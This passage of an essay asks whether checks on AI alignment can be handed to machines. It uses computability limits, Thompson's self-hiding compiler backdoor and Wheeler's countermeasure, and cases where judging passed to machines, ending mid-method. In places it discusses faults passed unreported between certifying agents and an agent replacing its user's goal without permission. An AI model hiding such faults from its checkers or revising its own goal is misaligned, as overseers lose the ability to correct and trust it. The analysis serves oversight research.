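Li and colleagues' next result is about what a system will do later, and it uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

Take any program P with input x, and build a system around them. The system starts out pursuing its authorized goal. At each step it also runs one more instruction of P, and if P ever stops, the system switches to a different goal for good. So

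the system keeps its goal forever ↔ P never stops on x

A program that could always tell whether an AI system will keep its goals could also be used to tell whether any given program will stop, and Turing showed that no program can always do that. A committee of AI judges can't do it either, because programs that work together by fixed rules amount to one larger program.

A human would do better than a program only if she could solve the halting problem, and there is little sign that people can. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem never stops, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that, and their proof doesn't provide a way to decide whether any given program stops. Li and colleagues accept that anything able to certify in this way would have to do what no program can. They write that showing a human could do it "requires a separate argument",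 which they don't supply.

Developers also have ways around the theorem, which applies to an unlimited future and to a class of systems that includes the awkward ones just described. A program can check those systems over any fixed period by simulating them. A certifier could answer "don't know" in hard cases, and a developer could build only systems whose good behavior it can prove.

The paper connects these limits with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with rules that a machine could list, can't prove its own consistency. Turing explored adding the system's consistency as a new axiom, then repeating the step for the stronger system. With well-chosen steps, every true statement of a certain basic kind eventually becomes provable. But no mechanical test can always pick out the valid steps, and Turing called the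 ability to recognize them "intuition".

This is the closest the mathematics comes to supporting a necessary role for humans, and the support is weak. The fact that no mechanical test always succeeds doesn't mean that people always do. Gottlob Frege believed in the axioms he had chosen as a foundation for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be weak evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. An AI's assurance that it is aligned has a similar weakness. Both call for an outside check, but the theorems don't require a person to do it.

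### How far apart the checks can be

Since nobody can certify every system forever in advance, Li and colleagues want checks while the system runs. They divide its work into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits, tests and retries. If each unit is correct with probability at least p when all the earlier ones were, a stretch of L units is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. To keep that figure at or above a target τ, a check has to come at least every

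L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

units, where the brackets mean rounding down. For p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5 that is 13 units. For p = 0.99 it is 68, so more reliable systems need fewer checks.

How good the checks are matters as well. Suppose that each one leaves correct work alone and repairs faulty work with probability at least q = 0.99. A task of 100 units with a check every 13 has eight checks, and the chance that any of them leaves an error in place is at most

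1 − (0.95¹³ + (1 − 0.95¹³) × 0.99)⁸ ≈ 0.038

The formula is the same whether q belongs to a person or a program. Either way, q has to be measured, and Li and colleagues warn against assuming it is high for people. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

### Who may change the goal

The paper's claim that human judgment is "ineliminable" comes from the premise that only a human or institutional principal has the authority to set or revise the goal, not from the paper's mathematics. Li and colleagues call this a normative question, and they limit the claim to AI systems that serve human purposes.

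They distinguish clarifying a goal from revising it. If someone asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, the agent can gather evidence on whether she meant to include the old drafts. If it decides that the team would be better off without the folder, it has set a new goal and needs her permission, however good the idea is, so she again has the authorizing role.

Part of the premise is true by definition, since a principal is whoever has authority over the goal. The substantive claim is that the principal must be a human or an institution, and serving human purposes doesn't quite guarantee that. A trustee may serve a child who has never given him an instruction, and an AI might likewise set goals for other AIs on people's behalf. Its authority would still have to trace back to people or institutions, as Li and colleagues require, since no AI can appoint itself.

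But people could also give that authority away permanently. When Li and colleagues write that the connection to human authority "must not be severed", they are saying what people ought to do. The proofs don't show that severing it is impossible.

Institutions also complicate the claim. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a discount after his trip, which the airline didn't allow. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It held the airline responsible for the promise without requiring that any employee had approved it. An institution can have authority and responsibility while machines do nearly all of its judging.

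### The compiler that hid its own flaw

Computer security has had a version of the regress for decades. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the binary code that a computer runs. The compiler is itself a program, so an earlier compiler had to build it. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed how a flaw can pass down this chain without leaving a trace in the source code.

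Ken Thompson first altered a compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler. He could then build the corrupted compiler once and delete the alterations from the source. After that, people could read every line of the source, find nothing wrong, compile it with the corrupted compiler, and get another corrupted compiler.

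Stepwise certification of AI runs the same risk if Agent 0 passes Agent 1 a fault that also stops Agent 1 from reporting the fault in Agent 2. A developer's written standard is a little like the source code, because people can read it and approve every word while the trained model does something else.

Thompson's moral was that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself, and that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. This sounds like a case for ending the chain with a human. In his story, however, the human at the start of the chain is the one who planted the flaw. (He made the point himself, warning especially against companies that employ people like him.)

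David A. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, found a way to detect the attack. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A is supposed to be what results when A compiles its own source code. Wheeler takes a different compiler, T, and proceeds as follows:

1. He uses T to compile A's source code. The result, X, won't match A bit for bit, because T writes binary code in its own way, but it should do the same job.
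2. He uses X to compile A's source code again. If A is honest, X and A follow the same instructions, so the new compiler should match A exactly.

If the new compiler is identical to A, the source code accurately represents A. If A contains Thompson's trick and T doesn't help to hide it, the new compiler won't contain the trick and the two files will differ. A program can compare them. The method assumes that a compiler gives the same result each time it compiles the same source, as most compilers can. Wheeler proved that the method works under his stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including a large industrial one and one he had deliberately corrupted.

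T doesn't have to be a better compiler than A. Wheeler explains on his page about the method that T can be slow, and even malicious, as long as its malice doesn't affect this particular test. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose T after the attack. Simply switching from A to T wouldn't give this protection, because everything would then depend on T.

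In a mailing-list thread with the same title as the dissertation, Gadi Evron (2009) told Wheeler that the chain of trust could go on forever, until at some point you take something on "blind faith". Wheeler agreed that people have to accept some components, but denied that the faith is blind once an independent tool has checked them. Evron replied that one then has to trust the second tool. Both seem right, since each independent check makes an undetected fault less likely but none brings certainty. If one compiler in a hundred were corrupt, independently of the others, two compilers would both be corrupt one time in 10,000, and most such pairs still wouldn't have matching flaws.

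According to Wheeler, passing the test shows that people can find out what a compiler does by reading its source code, which is far easier than reading binary code. It doesn't show that the compiler is harmless, so someone still has to read the source code.

AI judges have no check as good as this. Two honest compilers built from the same source should agree on every bit, but two sound judges of alignment may reasonably disagree, and two bad ones may agree because they share an error. A trained model also has no source code that people could read in place of the model. A second, unrelated judge is still worth having for Wheeler's reason, which is that an attacker or a fault has to get past both.

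### Where the chain can stop

Checking against a standard is different from setting one, and the chain of checking seems to need a human at the end only when the two are confused. Until 2019, the kilogram was by definition the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. A cook could have tested her kitchen weight against a more accurate one, and that one against a better one, until she reached the cylinder. No expert had to declare each weight correct. In 2018 governments voted to define the kilogram by a constant of nature instead. They had the authority to do that, but the cook couldn't learn from their vote whether her weight was accurate.

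For alignment, the arguments support ending the chain of accuracy checks with an independent check, though only provisionally and never with certainty. The final check can be a human verdict, but it doesn't have to be. Under these arguments, the right to change the standard is reserved for people, as long as the system is supposed to serve them and they haven't given that right away.

The right to change an AI's goals is of little use without a way to check that the change took effect. Li and colleagues leave open whether an authorized change of goal still takes effect once a system is running. Suppose a city council tells the AI that runs its buses to put safety ahead of punctuality, and the AI reports that it has done so. The council had the authority to give the order, but to learn whether the buses have slowed down, it needs a speed camera or some other source of data that doesn't depend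 on the AI.

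## Cases in which judging passed from human experts to machines

Police officers once judged a driver's speed by eye or with a stopwatch, and machines such as speed cameras now do most of that work. Cases like this are some evidence of how far AI judging could go. If people gave up judgments that had seemed to need a human and lost nothing by it, the full-delegation view holds at least for those categories. If they kept part of the judgment for themselves every time, the part they kept matters. Few of the machines were AI judges (most were formulas, cameras and proof checkers), but people still let them decide.

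### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and combines the facts in his head. In statistical prediction, someone puts the facts into a fixed formula such as

risk = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

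where each x is a fact about the prisoner, like his age or number of earlier convictions, and each weight w comes from the records of past prisoners. Meehl found about twenty studies that had compared the two methods. The formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly all of them.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' judgments with statistical formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas, and clinicians did even worse by comparison when they had interview data.

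Formulas can outperform experts partly because they are more consistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to clinicians' own diagnoses, and it was more accurate than most of the clinicians it imitated, presumably because they weighed the same facts differently from one day to the next.

An average over so many kinds of prediction is a poor guide to any one of them. It also doesn't distinguish missing a disease from raising a false alarm, a difference that may matter more to a patient than overall accuracy. Meehl himself described a case where an expert should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. A better machine could take the broken leg into account, so the example counts against simple formulas and not against machines in general.

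Lenders and insurers adopted formulas widely, but clinicians mostly didn't. Meehl blamed ignorance of the evidence, fear of losing work, attachment to theories, professional self-image, and a feeling that it is dehumanizing to put a patient into an equation. That feeling may be a good reason for someone to listen to the patient, but not for thinking the listener will predict better. So if experts kept making a judgment for decades, that is weak evidence that a human had to make it.

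Where formulas took over, people still chose what to predict and how much risk to accept. The standard of judgment could also change without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit another crime, but the records contain only arrests and convictions, so a formula fitted to them predicts whether he will be arrested or convicted again.

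### Line judges at Wimbledon

Tennis had a clearer standard, because a ball is out if it lands wholly outside the line. Line judges made that call at Wimbledon for nearly 150 years. From 2007 to 2024, players could challenge a call, and a video review decided whether it was right (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). The tournament removed the line judges in 2025. Automated calling was by then standard across professional tennis, although the French Open still used people (eNCA, *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions*, 2025).

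The years of challenges tested the accuracy of the line judges but not of the machine, because the machine's answer was final. Testing the machine requires a separate record of where the ball landed, such as high-speed film.

On July 6, 2025, the line-calling system failed on Centre Court during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. According to the club's statement in Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*, someone had accidentally turned it off on one side of the court for a full game. It missed three calls. The chair umpire, who did not know it was off, made two of them himself. The third was on a shot by Kartal that landed clearly beyond the baseline when Pavlyuchenkova needed one point to win the game. The umpire stopped play, consulted a review official and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the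 match.

Nobody called Kartal's shot out, and it was out. The umpire's decision to replay the point was final, like a ruling by Hart's scorer, but it didn't change where the ball had landed. So line calls never had a constitutive role, and a machine that measures better can take them over without losing anything that the calls were for. (Players may miss the line judges for other reasons. Karen Khachanov, whom RNZ (2025) quoted after yet another error that week, said that the courts seemed too big without them and players felt lonely.)

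The club blamed human error. KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake* reports that the club then removed the operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking by hand. The club told Sky Sports that this error could not happen again. That is probably true, but operators might have wanted the switch if the system ever began making bad calls. The umpire was in his chair throughout, ready to step in, but this didn't help much because he thought the system was working.

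### A strike zone that a machine can measure

Baseball umpires have an old saying, usually credited to Bill Klem, that a pitch is nothing until the umpire calls it. A pitch the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it misses. The ball-or-strike call is a better candidate for a constitutive judgment than the line call, because the edges of the zone were never very clear.

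Until 2026, umpires in Major League Baseball judged the strike zone by eye and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains, typically by the batter's stance. Its top and bottom therefore depended on how he stood, and each umpire saw it slightly differently. Such a zone suits a machine badly, so for the automated ball-strike system (ABS) the league replaced it with a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* gives its dimensions as 17 inches wide, with a top at 53.5% of the player's height without cleats and a bottom at 27%.

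For a batter who is six feet tall, or 72 inches, the top of the zone is at 0.535 × 72 = 38.5 inches and the bottom is at 0.27 × 72 = 19.4 inches. The zone doesn't move if he crouches. A curveball that clips the front of the zone but drops below it before the middle of the plate is a ball under the new rule, though it could be a strike under the old one. *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* describes how one independent party measures each player's height and another verifies the result.

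The league set these numbers after years of trying automated calls in the minor leagues, rather than taking them from the old rulebook. Michigan Public (2025) reports that officials lowered the strike zone after players found it taller than they expected. The players' expectations came from years of facing human umpires, so the umpires' habits helped set the standard that the machine now enforces. Once the numbers were in place, an umpire's call could be found wrong by an inch.

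In Major League Baseball, umpires still call every pitch, but a batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call to the automated ball-strike system. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one whenever the umpire was right. In an internal league poll of players and field staff in the top minor league, 54% preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone, and 8% preferred having a machine call every pitch. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) counted 4,452 challenges by mid-June, of which 53.3% overturned the call. That rate is higher than umpires' overall error rate because players challenge only the calls they doubt. Catchers won 59.4% of their challenges and batters 47.4%, perhaps because a catcher has the better view.

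Klem was right that a call gives a pitch its official status, since a wrong call stands if nobody challenges it. But he was wrong if he meant that a call could not be mistaken. Players had always complained of bad calls, and they would hardly have done so if they had been playing "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says. The old rule did leave the umpire some choice about pitches at the edges of the strike zone, and his call may have settled whether those were strikes. The league removed much of that discretion by defining the zone more precisely.

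Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) treats the move to automated calls as a formal redefinition of a strike. The site, which grades umpires, adopted the new rectangular strike zone for 2026 but did not change its older grades, so it might mark the same call on the same pitch correct in 2025 and wrong in 2026. The machine therefore does a slightly different job, which the league designed with a machine in mind, rather than simply doing the umpire's old job more accurately.

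Umpires kept some discretion. If an overturned call affects a play on the bases, they decide where the runners should go by judging what would have happened if the call had been different. The league defines the strike zone as a rectangle but has no comparable definition for this judgment.

### From referees to proof checkers

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof that combined about 250 pages of text with enormous computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned twelve referees to the proof, while most papers get one to three.

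Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees reviewed the proof for years, until they were exhausted and quit. They had found no errors and said they were 99% certain that the proof was sound, but they couldn't check all of the computer code. The full proof came out in 2006 without complete certification.

Hales had meanwhile launched a project to bypass the referees. He and his collaborators rewrote the argument for a proof assistant, a tool for writing formal proofs that also checks them. They completed the work in August 2014 and described it in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017). The proof took around twenty person-years and half a million lines of code, and one part of the check needed about 5,000 hours of processor time. The part of the main program that everything depends on is only a few hundred lines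 long, so people could examine it very closely. The team considered such a proof orders of magnitude more reliable than ordinary peer review.

A proof checker can't tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one people wanted. Hales's team wrote the Kepler conjecture as a claim about the centers of balls of radius 1, which must lie at least 2 apart. For every such packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1,

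number of centers within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

Dividing both sides by r³ shows that this is Kepler's claim. The left side becomes roughly the share of a large spherical container that the balls fill, and the right side becomes π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r shrinks toward zero, leaving π/√18, or about 74%, the density of the grocer's pyramid.

If someone had swapped two phrases and written that for every r there is a c, the statement would be trivially true, because only finitely many centers fit inside any container and a large enough c could be chosen for each r. A proof assistant would accept a short proof of it, and Kepler's question would still be open. Hales and colleagues therefore include checking that the right theorem was formalized among a human auditor's tasks. Hales thinks the weakest link in the project is a statement that people translated by hand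 from one proof assistant to another.

AI systems now produce proofs that nobody could referee by reading them. In September 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the most widely used proof assistant. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that Claude produced it in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. That November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came as Lean code with no paper. Reading its 17 million lines at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

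The Lean community certified it in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions:

- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
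- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The fourth condition mattered because, two months earlier, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had revealed a bug in Lean that let through a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean's developers fixed the bug. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have also been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. People still have to make that assumption, but the checking no longer depends on a referee who might miss an error because they're tired.

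The referees' verdict was only ever evidence that a proof was correct. In 1993 a journal published a purported proof of the Kepler conjecture by Wu-Yi Hsiang, but acceptance didn't make the argument a proof, and Hales later published counterexamples to it. Checking that a formal statement matches the informal one also seems to give only evidence of a match, since an expert can misread a definition and an AI could catch her mistake. For the Riemann hypothesis, the human part of this check had been reduced to vetting a few definitions, which experts had done before anyone had a proof.

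noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), which discusses ten theorems that OpenAI published in August with Lean proofs, notes that a person still has to read each statement and decide whether it answers a question worth asking. Kevin Buzzard, who has led a community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, tested Anthropic's proof of the theorem and remarked that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof decades earlier, so they learned little from another confirmation that the theorem was true.

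The standard for accepting a proof has shifted too. A referee who approved a proof usually understood it, so other mathematicians could infer from her approval both that the theorem was true and that someone understood the proof. A Lean certificate shows that the theorem is true, but not that anyone understands why. Pierre Deligne, a geometer who dislikes computer proofs, said in 2003 that he believes a proof if he understands it. By his standard, the checker has taken over only half of the referee's job. The Lean and Mathlib communities seem to agree that the work of understanding remains, since they look forward to work that will explain the new ideas in the Riemann proof.

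### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people who have it need regular eye examinations. In the past, a specialist examined the eye or read photographs of it. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, a system that makes the diagnosis itself. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at primary care clinics.

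The trial compared the system's answers with those of expert graders at a reading center in Wisconsin, who used a published severity scale. The graders worked from wide-angle stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans, which show more than the simpler pictures the system used, so they had better evidence when they disagreed with the system.

The system detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, exceeding the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% that Abràmoff and Lavin had set beforehand. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate may be below 85%. The system could read the pictures of 96.1% of participants. Medicine Iowa quotes Abràmoff as saying that this last figure becomes very important when no human oversees the diagnosis.

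Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At these rates the machine finds 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 of the 900 healthy people, so roughly half of its referrals are false alarms. A specialist can correct the false alarms, but nobody corrects the 13 missed cases until those patients' next examination, because the clinic has told them they are fine. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would otherwise have had no examination, and on how many cases a specialist would have missed.

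The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the system in April 2018, the first time it had let an AI diagnose without a doctor interpreting the result. The system was designed to judge only whether a person has more than mild diabetic eye disease, while an eye doctor might also have noticed other problems, such as glaucoma. People still handled follow-up examinations and treatment, and they decided how many missed cases to accept, a decision built into the thresholds. The trial design could be a model for testing AI judges.

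### Grades for exams that nobody sat

In 2020 the British government canceled school exams because of the pandemic. Students in England still needed grades for university. Examiners had previously read what each student wrote, but without exams they had nothing to read, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to produce the grades.

Teachers sent in a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the algorithm set the spread of grades mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and adjusted it for the current students' earlier attainment. It then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If it gave a class two A grades, the third student in the ranking couldn't get one, however good she was. Students in very small classes received the grades their teachers had predicted.

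Ofqual's evidence was about the system as a whole. The algorithm kept national results close to those of earlier years, whereas teachers' predictions would have raised them sharply. But when the results came out on August 13, nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested, and on August 17 the government agreed to give each student the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher.

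A human official with the same rankings and averages could hardly have done better for an individual student, though people often cite this case as a failure of machine judgment. The problem was that a student's grade now depended on what students at her school usually got instead of what she wrote in an exam. A grade is partly a reward for something a person has done, and these students never had the chance to do it. Even a perfect forecast could not have replaced the exam, just as a perfect election forecast could not replace the vote.

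The teachers' grades were also forecasts, and they were generous. People accepted them more easily because most students got better results from them, and perhaps also because they came from someone who knew the student. Nobody has shown that they were more accurate. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the public wouldn't accept this handover, but weak evidence that people judge better than algorithms.

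### When courts presumed that the computer was right

In Britain, subpostmasters run local Post Office branches and are responsible for the money in them. In the late 1990s the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that compared the cash a branch should have with what the subpostmaster declared. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster.

English criminal courts once required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that Parliament repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, in 1999, and that courts then presumed computers worked. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, gives the classic wording, under which courts presume "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption makes sense for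 a parking meter, but it is less suited to a national accounting system, which can fail in one branch while working perfectly in another.

Horizon had faults that could produce false shortfalls. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of its figures. In the previous 11 years there had been 90 convictions. That is a rise from about eight a year to more than 50, and anyone who compared the figures might have asked whether subpostmasters had really become six times as dishonest. (Horizon might have been catching thefts that the old paper accounts missed, but that was exactly the thing to check.)

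In practice, a defendant who wanted to challenge the presumption needed evidence of faults in software she couldn't inspect. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* nevertheless describes the threshold for a challenge as low, and once she had met it, the prosecution would have had to prove that the system was reliable. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, traces how the Post Office relied on the presumption in these prosecutions until a High Court judgment in December 2019 found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament passed an act in 2024 to quash convictions of this kind.

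Formally, magistrates and juries still decided whether each defendant was guilty, and Horizon only supplied evidence. But the magistrates and juries lacked the means to tell when they should acquit. If a court has to presume that the computer is right, and the defendant cannot show otherwise, the computer's figure comes close to deciding the case.

The Horizon case shows that judging can pass to a machine without anyone testing it first. Nobody had to prove that Horizon met any standard, because the law assumed it did. Horizon was an accounting program with bugs, so its errors are not evidence of how accurate AI judges could become. The British government later invited views on changing the presumption, and its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, concedes that the scandal had shown the presumption's limits. After the public inquiry published the first volume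 of its report in July 2025, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described the presumption as current law and called for urgent reform. It added that the courts service had covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to go missing.

### What the lasting handovers have in common

In the handovers that lasted, someone could say what would make a verdict right without mentioning who delivered it.

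| Verdict | What makes it right | Who chose that standard |
|---|---|---|
| A parolee is high-risk | How often people like him are convicted again | The officials who picked the outcome to predict |
| A tennis ball is out | Where it landed | The sport's rule-makers |
| A pitch is a strike | Whether the ball touched the rectangle | The baseball league |
| A proof is valid | Whether each step follows from the axioms | The mathematicians who adopted the axioms |
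| A patient has diabetic eye disease | The state of her retina, on a published scale | The doctors who drew up the scale |

A clear standard was not enough for machine judging to succeed. The amount of cash in a Post Office branch is as plain a fact as where a ball landed, and Horizon still got it wrong for years. What mattered was whether anyone could catch the machine's mistakes. The makers of IDx-DR had to compare it with experts who had better images, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun a Lean proof with a different checker. The subpostmasters had no comparable way to check Horizon. The check at Wimbledon was crude, but the players and a large television audience could see that the ball was out.

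The standard did not have to exist beforehand either, since baseball made one. People can often sharpen a vague standard if they want a machine to apply it, which weakens the idea that some judgments cannot pass to machines because they are too vague. Sharpening the standard may change what people are judging, though, and how much that matters depends on the purpose of the judgment. If the league moves the strike zone by an inch, the new zone is the strike zone, and both teams play by it. But if a health service redefined eye disease as whatever its camera could detect, patients whose damage did not show up in the pictures would still lose their sight.

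None of the lasting cases clearly involved a constitutive judgment. The umpire's calls at the blurry edge of the old strike zone come closest. The league removed most of the discretion from those calls and gave the machine the measurement that remained; nobody built a device that exercised discretion better than an umpire.

The machines do more than gather evidence, though, because their verdicts change the official state of the game, as a jury's verdict changes a defendant's legal status. When the line-calling system calls a ball out, the point is over, and when ABS overturns a called ball, the pitch becomes a strike. The machines have this authority because a league or tournament gave it to them, and it can withdraw that authority between seasons.

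### Two readings of the record

A defender of full delegation can read this history as showing that the boundary between human and machine judgment keeps moving. People once thought that predicting human behavior required a clinician's insight, that calling a strike required an umpire's eye, and that only a mathematician could certify a proof. Each time, a machine took over the central task, and people then described whatever was left as the essentially human part. On this reading, machines will next take over judging whether an AI does what people want.

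One reply is that judging passed to machines only where a fixed standard existed or someone made one. In these cases, machines took over checking whether something met the standard, but none chose the standard itself, such as where the strike zone should be, which theorems are worth proving, or how many missed diagnoses a country should accept.

Both readings fit the facts, partly because the cases are a biased sample. People tried machines first where verdicts were easy to check, so that is where the successes are. No machine in 1954 could propose a strike zone, but an AI today could draft one, predict how the players would like it and revise it before the season started, and the league might welcome the help. That such cases haven't happened before is weak evidence that they can't.

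But the second reading has an advantage that doesn't depend on the sample. We would expect machines to take over some evidential judgments successfully on either view. To support full delegation, the record would need a case in which a machine took over a constitutive or authorizing judgment and nothing was lost. If earning a grade is something a student has to do for herself, the closest attempt was the handover of English exam grades, which lasted four days.

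Judging whether an AI model is aligned resembles diagnosing eye disease more than calling balls and strikes, because people care about something beyond the written definition. A developer can write down what its model should do, precisely enough for an AI judge to score, and call the model aligned if it scores well. The judge could then take over as ABS did in baseball. But a model could satisfy every written rule and still fail the people who use it, so someone would have to keep comparing the rules with what those people want. Much of that comparison also depends on evidence, and an AI judge might come to do it well. However, a developer may not hear from anyone that its written standard is slightly wrong, whereas a baseball league that finds its strike zone too tall can ask the players and lower it.

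## What evidence would justify handing a category to AI judges

Accuracy tests can justify handing a category of judgment to AI only if people's judgments in that category served as evidence. When a person's judgment is itself an act, such as a patient's consent, showing that a machine can predict it does not justify a handover.

Evidence can still count against a constitutive or authorizing claim by showing that someone has misdescribed the category. Suppose a library requires the head librarian to approve every book purchase, and the stated reason is that she answers for the budget. If ten years of records show that she has rejected only books the library already owned, her approval has served as a check for duplicates, and a catalog search can do that. She may still answer for the budget, but she doesn't need to look at every book to do so. Evidence can also support such a claim. The protests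 over England's 2020 exam grades, for example, made it clear that a grade is partly something a student earns.

### Agreement with people

In a typical agreement study, researchers ask people and an AI judge to label the same items, then count how often the labels match. A good study also measures how often the people agree with one another. An AI that agrees with a radiologist 85% of the time looks poor if two radiologists agree with each other 98% of the time, but fairly good if they agree 80%.

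Agreement with human judges stops being a measure of an AI's quality once the AI is better than they are. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. An AI that gets the same 90 right, plus 4 of the 10 she missed, agrees with her 96% of the time. If it gets 8 of those 10 right, agreement falls to 92%, and if it gets all 10 right, agreement falls to 90%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove the general version for yes-or-no questions. If every system is right whenever the judge is right, and sometimes also when the judge is wrong, the judge ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order of accuracy. They had AI judges in mind, but the proof applies equally to human judges. In a more realistic test, they used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a large multiple-choice exam, to score the ten best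 models on that exam. The resulting ranking was far from the correct one, though not fully reversed.

A falling agreement rate may therefore mean that the AI has got worse or that it has overtaken its graders. To find out which, researchers can send the disagreements to experts who have time to look into them and don't know which answer came from the machine. The proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) cites a review of disagreements between clinicians and the AI of Doctronic, a health technology company. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of 500 online urgent-care visits. Where they differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of cases. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, so the exact figure calls for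 some caution. But if the reviewers were right, counting every mismatch as the AI's mistake would have been wrong at least a third of the time. This method works as long as experts can recognize the better answer when they see both, which is often easier than coming up with it.

Human labels also vary for two reasons. A tired grader may mark a polite email as rude and correct herself the next day, and a good AI judge may label that email correctly. Another email may be so borderline that careful people keep disagreeing about it, and there may be no correct label for an AI to find. Researchers can partly separate the two cases by having people label the same emails again after a rest and then discuss the ones they still dispute, which removes most of the mistakes. If people still disagree, more data about the AI won't resolve it, and somebody has to decide where rudeness begins.

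A high agreement rate can also be cheap. Suppose one agent run in a hundred involves misconduct, and a judge flags one run in a hundred at random. It agrees with the truth on

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 98%

of runs, and on average it even reports the right overall amount of misconduct, but its flags are worthless. Dorner and colleagues prove that no agreement rate short of 100% rules out this kind of emptiness. They also show how little a rate reveals about which of two models is better. With 95% agreement, and no other information about the judge's errors, one can safely rank only models whose true scores differ by more than ten percentage points. The best models often differ by one or two.

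### Would another person do better?

An agreement rate doesn't come with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, supply one by comparing the AI with the person it would replace. Their test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items. Suppose three nurses, Priya, Tom and Lena, label messages from patients as urgent or not urgent, and an AI labels the same messages:

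1. Leave Priya out. For each message, give the AI a score equal to the share of the other two nurses whose label it matched, and score Priya in the same way.
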